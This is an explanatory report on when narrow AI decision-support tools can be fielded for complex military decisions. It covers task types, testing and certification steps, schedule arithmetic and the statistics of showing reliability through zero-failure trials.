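# When narrow AI can be fielded for complex military decisions: testing, brittleness and deployment timelines

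## What is narrow AI decision support, and what counts as fielding it?

Narrow AI is software built and tested for one limited task or a small set of tasks, such as finding vehicles in satellite photographs or translating intercepted radio traffic. Armed forces put much of it into decision-support systems, which analyse information or propose options while a person formally makes the decision. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers now use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit a large number of examples. The program's later behaviour depends on those examples as much as on anything a programmer wrote, which is a large part of why it is difficult to test.

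Fielding means giving a system to operational users for use on watch or in combat. People arguing about how soon a force can field narrow AI often misunderstand each other because they have different systems in mind or mean different things by "fielded".

### From detecting objects to proposing plans

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort decision support tasks into describing, predicting and recommending. For testing, it helps to divide these tasks more finely and order them roughly from those whose outputs are easy to check to those whose outputs are nearly impossible to check.

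Object detection is among the easier tasks. A detector takes an image and draws a box around each shape it classifies as, say, a tank. Testers can score it against thousands of hand-labelled photographs, and people rarely dispute the labels.

Fusing reports means merging imagery, radar tracks, intercepted calls and patrol reports into one picture. Two sightings an hour apart may be one column of trucks or two, and often nobody knows which. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces. Some units have poor communications, while elsewhere a single sensor may flood the data stream and lead people and computers to rely on it too much.

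A program can compute where a ballistic missile will land from its track and well-understood physics, and a test range can confirm the result. Predicting what an enemy commander will do next is harder. Weather forecasters have physical laws and excellent instruments to work with, yet their forecasts hold for only about a week. Anyone predicting human decisions has neither. Some of the uncertainty will remain even with more data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. After enough tosses, an observer knows the odds precisely but still cannot predict the next toss. Armed forces have long used campaign models that rest on statistics and assumptions as well as physics, but researchers have adequately validated very few of them.

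The wording of a prediction also affects how well an analyst can evaluate it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the statement "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with the statement that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. An analyst can check the second statement against the record and consider whether the current case resembles the past ones.

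Ranking targets requires a value judgement. Israel's Lavender system combines phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, according to Wood and colleagues, who rely mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The highest scorers go forward for possible lethal action. Part of such a score is a guess about whether the person is a fighter, which investigators could in principle confirm. But deciding who matters most is a choice that no set of labelled examples can settle.

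The last category is courses of action, which are proposed plans for who does what, where and when. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, by the Italian army major Gallitelli (2025), examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff to compare. A commander carries out one plan at most, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have gone. The result also depends on how the enemy responds.

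The order is only rough. Computing where a missile will land is much easier than spotting a well-camouflaged launcher, even though prediction is higher on the list.

### What makes a setting complex

A camera that counts lorries at a depot gate works in a simple setting, because the lorries look much the same from day to day and their drivers have no reason to fool it. Planning a day's air missions for a US joint force is complex. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a planning cycle that needs 72 hours of lead time and routinely covers hundreds of targets. Planners match a weapon to each target, an aircraft to each weapon and a crew to each aircraft, then add escorts, electronic warfare, tankers and radio frequencies. Often no ideal match exists for every target, and they have to repeat the process. If one tanker drops out, every sortie that relied on its fuel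 needs a new plan. The first element of complexity is that many systems act on one another, so sound answers to each small problem may not add up to a sound plan.

Information is also incomplete. Even US Army units' reports of their own ammunition stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The enemy hides its most valuable equipment and plants false signals. It also adapts. Once it works out which signs the software detects, it has every reason to stop showing them.

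Rare events also provide little data. The world has recorded hundreds of uprisings at most, compared with an enormous number of days of weather. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, adds that developers can get data on scenarios that have not yet occurred only by simulating them. Simulation works well for missiles and ships, whose mechanics engineers understand and can test, but badly for social and political behaviour. The events that matter most in war tend to have the least data, and that data is less useful because an opponent is working to make the next event unlike the last.

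The CSET brief by Probasco and colleagues proposes questions for a commander to ask before using a system. The first is whether the developers have tested it for the intended use. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily do well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. The commander should also ask whether the training examples support the system's conclusions, how the developers collected them and how often they are updated. The remaining questions concern the operators, whom the brief treats as part of the system because a tired officer may accept a wrong output that a rested one would have caught. The brief recommends qualifying operators, certifying units repeatedly, recording mishaps, and tying permission to use the system to a time and place so that a commander can withdraw it.

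It is a good checklist, but it sets no pass mark. A commander could answer every question and still not know whether a detector that is right 94 per cent of the time is good enough for the job.

### Where decision support stops

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguish such weapons from decision-support systems by how harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts someone only if a person believes the output and acts on it.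 Autonomous weapons are used at the moment of attack, but decision support has a wider role because it can shape the choice of targets beforehand and the assessment of damage afterwards.

Orders and settings partly determine which category a system belongs to, so it can cross the boundary without any change to its software. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports, however, that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Evidence gathered in one mode does not automatically apply to the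 other. For example, a test in which operators caught most of the false alarms is weak evidence for letting the system run without them.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and systems by which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. A tool for planning conventional strikes is not part of NC3, but it may still affect it. SIPRI (2025) warns that decision-support systems that push leaders to react faster may raise the risk of miscalculation and affect decisions that could end in nuclear escalation.

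### How a narrow part comes to serve a broad decision

An army might have a detector that only finds a certain type of missile launcher in satellite images. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a series of steps that such a detector might feed into. Imagery shows concealed vehicles at a site. Other software combines that with intercepted calls and social-media posts by people living nearby, then places the site on a ranked list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks the site and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, this time using only aircraft already on station. The one munition available has a larger blast radius, so a commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

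The detector only drew a box around a shape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles, which would look excellent in a test report. In a region with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, it would flag 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so more than half of the flags reaching the planning tool would be wrong. The intercepts may weed out most of those errors, or the analyst may get a ranked list with a confidence figure and never open the image. Testing the detector alone cannot show which of these will happen, because that depends on the rest of the chain.

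Many of these tools now include large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, which complicates the word "narrow". Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, the best-known US military tool of this sort. Such a model will answer almost any question, and nobody has tested it across that whole range, but it can be given a narrow job. The US Defense Department's GAMECHANGER uses a language model mostly to search and retrieve the department's own policy documents, and Wood and colleagues credit its "very narrow use case" with avoiding many of the usual problems. Probasco and colleagues criticise early demonstrations of the opposite extreme, an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. Both could run on the same model, so "narrow"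 describes the use that testers have examined and not always the model itself.

A tool built on a general-purpose model is narrow in name only if nothing in the software stops an operator from asking a different sort of question. People are tempted to use conversational tools for other tasks, which is why the CSET brief recommends software guardrails as well as written guidelines.

Wood and colleagues would go further and drop the term "AI" from these debates as far as possible. They argue that an objection to one system often does not apply to another. Clearview AI's face recognition raises problems of false matches and of bias linked to how people look. Primer's tool for analysing intercepted speech raises hardly any of these, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if it was not trained on the dialect. Treating the two as one category produces rules that suit neither.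 The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the paper leaves out the context of use for reasons of length, while accepting that context usually matters more than the system in deciding whether a use is permissible. A useful claim about fielding has to include that context. It would name a version of the launcher detector, the terrain and light in which it was tested, and the analyst who checks each image before it is passed on. Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the stated conditions in which a system has been tested and may be used.

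### What "fielded" can mean

News reports and official statements use "deployed" for at least four different events.

| Event | What has happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| First use by one unit | One headquarters tries the software in an exercise or operation, often with developers close by | Whether it works for other people in other places |
| Limited operational use | Named units rely on it for real decisions, within limits on task, place or time | Performance beyond those limits |
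| Formal programme status | The service gives it an approved requirement, a budget and a responsible office | Performance of any kind; this is an administrative fact |
| Full release | Every intended unit has it, with training, support and authority to use it | How later versions will behave |

The events need not come in that order. In wartime a tool may be in daily use long before it has a budget line.

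Suppose a company signs a contract in January to build the launcher detector by adapting software it already sells, and one headquarters uses it in an exercise in July. Several units start to rely on it in the third year, it becomes a formal programme in the fourth, and the last unit scheduled to receive it does so, with trained operators, six years after the contract. The company can truthfully say that it deployed the system in six months, and an auditor can truthfully say that deployment took six years. Counting from the research project that first collected the training images, rather than from the contract, could add years to both figures.

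Real systems also have several possible fielding dates. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the Maven Smart System in August 2020, that the system became central to the corps's targeting in 2022, and that every US combatant command had licences in early 2026. Even the 2026 date shows only that the commands could use the software, not that they relied on it.

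Software also keeps changing after release. When a model performs worse in new conditions, developers retrain it on new data. The National Academies study treats each retrained model as a newer version that someone must evaluate and redeploy, a cycle that repeats for as long as the model stays in service. A tool may therefore have been in wide use for years while its current version is a few weeks old.

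## What has to be done before a system is fielded, and which steps take the time?

Work that a programme has to repeat takes up most of the time. Managers of a conventional project estimate how long each job will take and add up the longest chain of dependent jobs. This method assumes that they know every job in advance and will do each one only once. That assumption generally fails for machine learning, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Developers train one model after another until one is good enough, and nobody knows beforehand how many that will take.

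The launcher detector, for instance, would go through nine steps, several of them repeatedly.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | A task that users cannot do well enough now | A requirement that testers can check |
| Collecting and labelling data | Raw images and expert labels | Separate sets of examples for training and testing |
| Training | The training set and a numerical measure of success | A candidate model |
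| Developmental testing | The model and examples it has never met | Measured performance and known weak spots |
| Integration | The model, the host software and the hardware | A working system with its own test results |
| Security authorisation | The system and the history of its data and software | Permission to run on military networks |
| Operational testing | The system, ordinary operators and realistic missions | Evidence about the job as users really do it |
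| Decision to field | All the evidence and the remaining risks | Full release, limited release or refusal |
| Monitoring and retraining | Records from real use | A new model, which needs testing in turn |

### From a request to a trained model

Setting requirements can cause the first delay, before anyone writes code. Requirements for ships and aircraft traditionally fix performance figures early and then go through long reviews. *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), warned that treating AI this way would cause unnecessary delay. It preferred the method of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drone video. Maven's staff searched military databases for needs that the services had already approved, matched commercial software to them, and then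 set measures that testers could check. The chapter accepted that with looser requirements, the contract may end up describing something other than what users need.

A precise figure can also be the wrong one. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-attack detector whose maker has an incentive to catch as many attacks as possible. The maker therefore penalises missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms multiply, possibly until troops cannot use the device. If soldiers discover this only when they try it, the maker has to train another model. Even a requirement to detect targets "as well as humans" is hard to test until someone decides whether that means the best human or the average one.

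Much of the work of preparing data is done by hand. Specialists remove corrupt files, correct labels and convert measurements to common units before they split the data into training and test sets. Developers typically hold back 10 to 30 per cent for testing, and outside testers may want a further share that the developers never see. Otherwise a model may score well only because its developers tuned it to the test examples. Operators also need to look at the data at this stage. If they first notice in a late trial that the images do not resemble the places where they work, the programme has to collect more.

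Contracts also cause delays. US procurement rules presume that the government will generally not pay for data, and standard clauses about "data" and "software" may not cover the training examples or the model. A company that regards these as its property may refuse to share them, and government testers must then run more tests because they cannot inspect them directly. The air force could not easily use its own data instead in 2023. The National Academies committee found that, with few exceptions, the service did not track, curate or store data in forms that AI developers could readily use.

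Training may need little human labour, but developers often have to change the data, the type of model or the surrounding software and then start again. How much this delays the whole product depends on whether they decided early on to make it useful without the model. For example, developers can release a planning tool before its launcher detector is ready if the tool is useful without it, but otherwise they have to delay the release until the detector works.

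### Testing the model, then the job

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a test framework, summarised in the Department of Defense's guidebook, with four overlapping areas. Testers examine the model by itself, the people working with it, the model inside a larger system, and the whole system under realistic mission conditions. The office wants testers to bring realistic conditions and real users into early work and to continue some tests after release, rather than treat the areas as four consecutive stages.

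In developmental testing, engineers find out what the model can do and where it fails. They need to measure average and worst performance separately, because a model that does well on average can still make occasional wild errors. Standard statistical designs may be enough to measure the average, but finding the worst cases takes a deliberate search in which each result guides the choice of the next test. Computers can speed up some of this work. One developer's test system on Project Maven cut the evaluation of a model from months to hours, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The committee added that such tools checked accuracy in isolation, mostly for computer vision, and did not yet fully cover whole systems. Even when a model can be scored quickly, a programme may still wait months for an aircraft to test it on.

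Engineers usually integrate a model in stages, running it first in a purely digital simulation, then with some real hardware, then in a prototype and finally in equipment close to the production version. Each stage takes more manual work than the one before. If a fault is traced to the model, its developers have to go back to training it, while their colleagues want to continue with the rest of the system.

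The larger system can also delay the model. One speaker told the National Academies committee about an AI component that was ready for rapid testing but had to wait because flight tests of its host system were late. Another described a programme owner who restricted updates to an AI component on his hardware platform. The committee therefore advised doing as much testing as possible before integrating the model into a complete weapon system.

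For security authorisation, certifiers need to check the finished code and also confirm that nobody has tampered with the training data and that the tools and models came from sources they can trust. The Department of Defense explains that programmes need cybersecurity, safety and interoperability certificates for both operational testing and fielding, so one late certificate can block both. Frequent retraining adds work, because officials must judge each time whether the revised model is still close enough to the one they accepted.

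In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it out. The CDAO framework calls for representative service members instead of engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. It also calls for tests during spikes in workload, when a display that seemed clear in the office may become hard to read. Before these tests start, reviewers look for unexplained behaviour in the earlier results and for evidence that operators can notice a malfunction and stop it.

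Projects often lose time by waiting until this point to involve users. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives an example in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. A dogfighting program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the researchers put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited them led pilots to switch it off and end the test. Wallin recommends involving operators from the start of development. This is one anecdote, but it shows that a simulation with no pilot on board can miss a problem that stops the first flight.

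### The argument behind a decision to field

After the trials, someone has to decide whether to release the system fully, release it to a few units or send it back. The decision needs more than favourable test reports. An assurance case sets out a claim that the system is acceptable for a particular use, the evidence for that claim, and the argument that connects the two.

According to the Department of Defense, operators need good grounds to believe that the system will dependably do its job when they use it correctly, that it will dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. A high score on held-out images is mainly evidence for the first of these.

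Suppose a programme claims that analysts at one headquarters can use version 4 of the launcher detector to decide which desert images to examine first. It has good evidence that the detector works, since version 4 found 95 per cent of the launchers in several thousand images that its developers had never used. The programme still has to show that the headquarters will receive similar images, that launchers in its region look like those in the test, and that analysts will not treat every unflagged image as empty. If the test images came from a satellite and the headquarters relies on drones, the claim has almost no support, though every number in the report may be correct. The programme would then need to test version 4 on drone images or give a convincing reason why the difference does not matter, because testing it on another thousand satellite images would not fill the gap.

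Evidence from outside the test results can provide some of the missing support. A model can pass by luck, because any set of tests covers only a tiny part of what it may encounter. Diagnostic tools that show which parts of an image influenced the answer help testers judge whether the model passed for a sensible reason. Development records also help. If accuracy rose or fell sharply each time the developers retrained the model, a reviewer should expect the next update to be unpredictable too.

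Engineers can also change the design to make the argument easier. With runtime assurance, a monitor checks the model during use and switches to simpler, more dependable software when the model appears unable to handle the situation. This may support a claim about worst-case behaviour that testing the model alone could not. But it adds to the testing, because the programme must also show that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works and that the simpler software can do the job.

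A written argument is also useful whenever something changes. If the headquarters replaces its camera, testers can see which evidence depended on the old one and repeat those tests first. The weakness is that a programme office that wants to field its product may well write the argument itself. If the writing is fluent, readers who do not check the data may not notice that there was too little testing.

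### Why a fix reopens finished tests

The US Air Force traditionally tested an aircraft in two phases. In developmental testing, engineers checked that it was safe to fly and met its technical specification. In operational testing, representative crews checked that it could carry out its missions. If it failed operational testing, it went back to developmental testing; otherwise it went into service. Some years later the air force might declare it fully capable, which marked the end of its testing and development. The National Academies committee judged that this sequence had worked well for most weapons over 70 years but failed when testers applied it to AI.

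Aircraft and AI systems can both go back for repairs, but engineers can predict the effects of a repair better for aircraft. If they strengthen a bracket on a wing, they can use physics to work out which loads have changed and which tests to repeat. Retraining an AI model can alter settings throughout it, so a detector that has just learned to recognise launchers under snow may have become slightly worse at finding them in sand. The Department of Defense notes that performance changes with every retraining, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and that developers generally cannot predict which. The old model's test results are therefore only a guide to how the new one will perform.

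The committee expected later versions of a system to need shorter testing in most cases, depending on how much had changed. It still recommended a "mini" operational test before the release of any substantive update to a system whose failure could endanger lives or a mission. Testers might carry out this test in a realistic simulation.

That expectation can hold even though retraining is unpredictable. Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything, takes little effort when a computer can run the new model against stored images. It takes far more when the old evidence came from flights or from crews under pressure. Simulation helps only if someone has shown that it is realistic in the ways that affect the model. The Department of Defense cautions that a simulator already approved for conventional systems will probably need to be validated again,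 because models can react to details that people and ordinary software ignore.

Frequent updates make all this harder. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that older command software was upgraded every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of testing. AI updates may come within hours or days, he said. He doubted that every update could go back to a central test facility during a war and suggested qualifying some people to test AI within operational units. Such a person could plausibly run a new model against stored examples, but a unit already in combat would find it much harder to arrange a realistic trial of how a tired staff uses it.

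Testers also need to know when a model has begun to fail. An aircraft has to record the relevant sensor data and send it back to people who can label it and retrain the model. Many commercial products assume a constant, fast connection, which forward units often lack. The programme must also keep its test team and equipment after release, when a conventional programme might have reassigned people.

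### Testers, data and ranges

In 2023 the US Air Force had little of this in place. The National Academies committee found no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and described existing practice as largely ad hoc. One speaker told it, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E" (test and evaluation). The committee recommended finding out which AI skills the workforce had, moving qualified people into testing and placing some of them in operational units. It also wanted one senior official with the authority to push changes through, and investment in data storage, computing and simulated test ranges. It expected leaders to underestimate the cost.

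The exact size of the infrastructure gap was unknown. A CDAO study of the supply of and demand for test facilities concluded that no evidence-based analysis linked shortages to the programmes that needed the facilities.

The 2025 guidebook supplied some of the written advice that the committee had found lacking. It gives test teams a long list of questions about data, models, complete systems and performance after release, but leaves fuller treatment of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, to later editions. As of February 2025, the Department of Defense had no published procedure for validating machine-learning models, and measures of how well people and machines work as a team were still a subject of research. Testing also requires trained testers and time on a range, which written advice cannot provide.

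Shortages and repetition make each other worse. A manager who does not know when a model will be ready cannot book a range or a flight crew with confidence. If training overruns and the programme misses its slot, it may wait longer for the next slot than it spent fixing the model. The guidebook advises marking each test in the plan as a single event, a repeated one or a nearly continuous check, so that decision-makers can at least see where the uncertainty lies.

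Some delay is avoidable, because not every system needs the same scrutiny. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by treating all AI systems alike, when a tool for personnel administration needs very different tests from a weapon. Testers are scarce and would be more useful working on the weapon.

### An illustrative schedule

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much time repeated tests and fixes can add. Suppose that collecting data and building the first model take 4 months, each test takes 2 months, each fix 1 month and security authorisation 3 months. Every test has the same probability of success, p, and testing stops after the first pass.

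The expected number of tests is then 1/p. If one test in three succeeds, for instance, the programme needs three on average. It needs one fewer fix than tests, because the last test is a pass. The expected total in months is:

4 + 2(1/p) + 1(1/p − 1) + 3 = 6 + 3/p

| | p = 1/3 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected number of tests | 3 | 1.25 |
| Data and build (months) | 4 | 4 |
| Tests (months) | 6 | 2.5 |
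| Fixes (months) | 2 | 0.25 |
| Security authorisation (months) | 3 | 3 |
| **Expected total (months)** | **15** | **9.75** |

Which step takes the most time therefore depends on how often the model passes. At p = 1/3, halving the length of each test saves 3 months, twice as much as halving the authorisation time. At p = 0.8, halving the authorisation time saves slightly more than halving the length of each test.

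Individual programmes would vary widely around these averages. With p at 1/3, the average is 15 months, but a third of programmes would finish in 9 months and about one in eight would take 24 months or longer. A manager therefore could not promise 15 months with much confidence.

The same arithmetic can show how much time repeating a finished test adds. In this version, a developmental test and an operational test replace the single test, and each lasts 2 months and has an even chance of success. The expected total is 17 months if a fix after a failed operational test leaves the developmental results valid, and 22 months if every fix sends the model back to the start of testing.

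The model simplifies real schedules. It leaves out queues for ranges and crews, and the possibility that authorisation could run alongside testing or need repeating after a fix. It holds p constant, although a good repair should raise the chance of passing and a bad one may lower it. It covers only the first release, and it counts every pass equally, however few trials support it. A programme can raise p by building a better detector or by setting an easier test, and in the model the same rise in p shortens the schedule by the same amount either way.

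## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare failures have to be. A few hundred trials without a failure are good evidence that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses, and a test team can run that many in days. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would require about 3 million trials without a failure, far more than anyone can run with real equipment.

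### The zero-failure test

The launcher detector in the earlier examples missed 5 per cent of launchers. Suppose an army has a better version and wants evidence that the new version misses no more than 1 per cent. Each trial uses one image that contains a launcher, and the trial is a failure if the detector misses it.

Call the failure rate p. The detector gets one image right with probability 1 − p, and n images in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the trials are independent. Testers want a run so long that a detector with an unacceptable failure rate would be unlikely to complete it. For a confidence level C, they need:

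(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim: failure rate is at most | Trials without failure (95% confidence) | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 days |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 82 years |

For small p, n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − p is very close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and often use it to say that after n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence a failure rate of at most 3/n. A month at 100 trials a day gives 3,000 trials, enough to claim a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent. Going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence takes only about half as many trials again, raising the first figure in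 the table from 299 to 459, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower always takes about ten times as many.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the detector missed at least 1 per cent of launchers, it would have less than a one-in-20 chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. This is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the detector is good enough. That probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the trials.

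### What one failure costs

If the detector misses one launcher, the testers can still make the 1 per cent claim, but the test has to be longer. They need enough trials that a bad detector would have at most a 5 per cent chance of failing once or not at all. That takes 473 trials, or 628 if the detector misses two launchers. For the 0.01 per cent claim, a single failure raises the number of trials from 29,956 to about 47,400, which adds almost six months at 100 trials a day.

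Even a good detector is likely to fail this test. A detector that misses 0.5 per cent of launchers, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a detector must miss no more than about one launcher in 5,800. A manager who schedules exactly 299 trials is therefore relying on the detector being far better than required.

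### More conditions, more trials

The detector may have to work in four climates, with three types of sensor, by day and by night, which makes 24 combinations. Testing each of them to the 1 per cent standard takes 24 × 299 = 7,176 trials without a failure, or 72 days. If the detector also has to cope with five kinds of camouflage, the total rises to 35,880 trials and almost a year.

Even these totals are too low if the army wants to rely on all the results together. Suppose the detector misses exactly 1 per cent of launchers in each of the 24 combinations. It then has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for any one combination by luck, and about a 70 per cent chance of passing at least one. To keep that overall chance down to 5 per cent, the testers need 615 trials for each combination, or 14,760 in all.

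A programme short of time could instead spread 299 trials over all 24 combinations and make a single claim about the average miss rate. If the combinations are equally common, a detector with an average miss rate of 1 per cent could miss 24 per cent of launchers in one combination and none in the others. A unit that works only in that combination would then face the 24 per cent miss rate.

### What the arithmetic assumes

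The formula holds only if the trials are independent, come from the same mix of situations as real use, and all test the same system.

Test results can easily fail to be independent. Thirty frames from one drone pass show the same launcher in the same light, so if the detector finds it in the first frame, it will probably find it in the rest. Suppose that 3,000 images come from 100 flights, 30 from each, and that results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction for clustered samples divides 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the images are equivalent to about 194 independent trials. The rule of three then supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat independence as at best an approximation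 even for a monitor that makes separate decisions while a car is driving.

The mix of situations matters because a system's failure rate depends on its setting. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Machine learning has the same problem when field data differ from test data.

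Retraining breaks the last condition. Under a strict reading of the formula, the trial count restarts at zero whenever the model changes. A programme that runs 100 trials a day and updates its model every month can therefore never show, from testing alone, that its failure rate is much below 0.1 per cent. This is awkward for the Pentagon, whose developmental test office describes fixed configurations as "a thing of the past" on its page about *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

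An enemy can deliberately break all three conditions. Suppose the detector passes 29,956 trials and its few remaining failures all involve one unusual kind of netting. That netting is very rare in the test images, so the 0.01 per cent claim is correct for those images. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, it can put the netting on every launcher, and the detector may miss nearly all of them at once. The failures are no longer independent or rare, and the developers have to change the model, which restarts the count. More trials with the old mix of images would not have helped.

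### Very low failure rates

Engineers ran into the limits of this kind of testing long before machine learning, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini showed why such a strict requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that failure rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure.

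They then asked what a tester could conclude from a long run without failure. If the tester assumes a constant failure rate but has no prior knowledge of what it is, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the tester should estimate a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that it will run for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the tester would first need to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

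Fixing faults as testing reveals them makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from the testing of a command and control system. The total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. Testers tend to hit the common faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

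Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for a similar requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure would be 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but some systems receive only one a day. If testers could run each of those daily inputs in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. A planning tool that receives a few requests a day looks like such a system. But someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, and for a strike plan that may take a panel of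 officers an afternoon.

Driverless cars are the best-known machine learning example. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| What the test would show, at 95% confidence | Miles | Years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Death rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no deaths during the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
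| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| A death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 |

The last row shows that it takes many trials to establish that a system is "better than a human". The same formula gives a similar pattern for the launcher detector. Suppose that analysts miss 1 per cent of launchers and the detector's true miss rate is 0.8 per cent. Showing that the detector is better, with the same confidence and the same chance of detecting the difference, takes about 12,400 trials, compared with 299 trials without a failure to show that it misses no more than 1 per cent.

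Kalra and Paddock also found that the amount of testing needed depends heavily on which failure is measured. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so 1.6 million miles without a crash, about a month of driving, would be enough to show a crash rate no higher than the human rate. Within days, a military programme can likewise measure how often a system misses launchers, but not how often it causes a strike on the wrong building if the programme expects that once in a million uses. Evidence about the common failure is informative about the rare one only if the programme can explain how the first leads to the second.

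Reliability figures can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Many military requirements are much less strict than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini observed that armed forces often accept lower safety standards than civil operators do, because sophisticated equipment also protects its users from the enemy. A 1 per cent claim may be enough for a tool that suggests which images an analyst should open first.

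### Testing fewer combinations

Combinatorial testing is meant to reduce the number of combinations of conditions that testers have to cover. It assumes that most failures come from one or two conditions at a time, such as a sensor that does badly in the dark whatever the climate. Testers build a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. Four climates, three sensors and two times of day make 24 combinations, but 12 of them cover every pair. Ten conditions with three settings each make 59,049 combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair.

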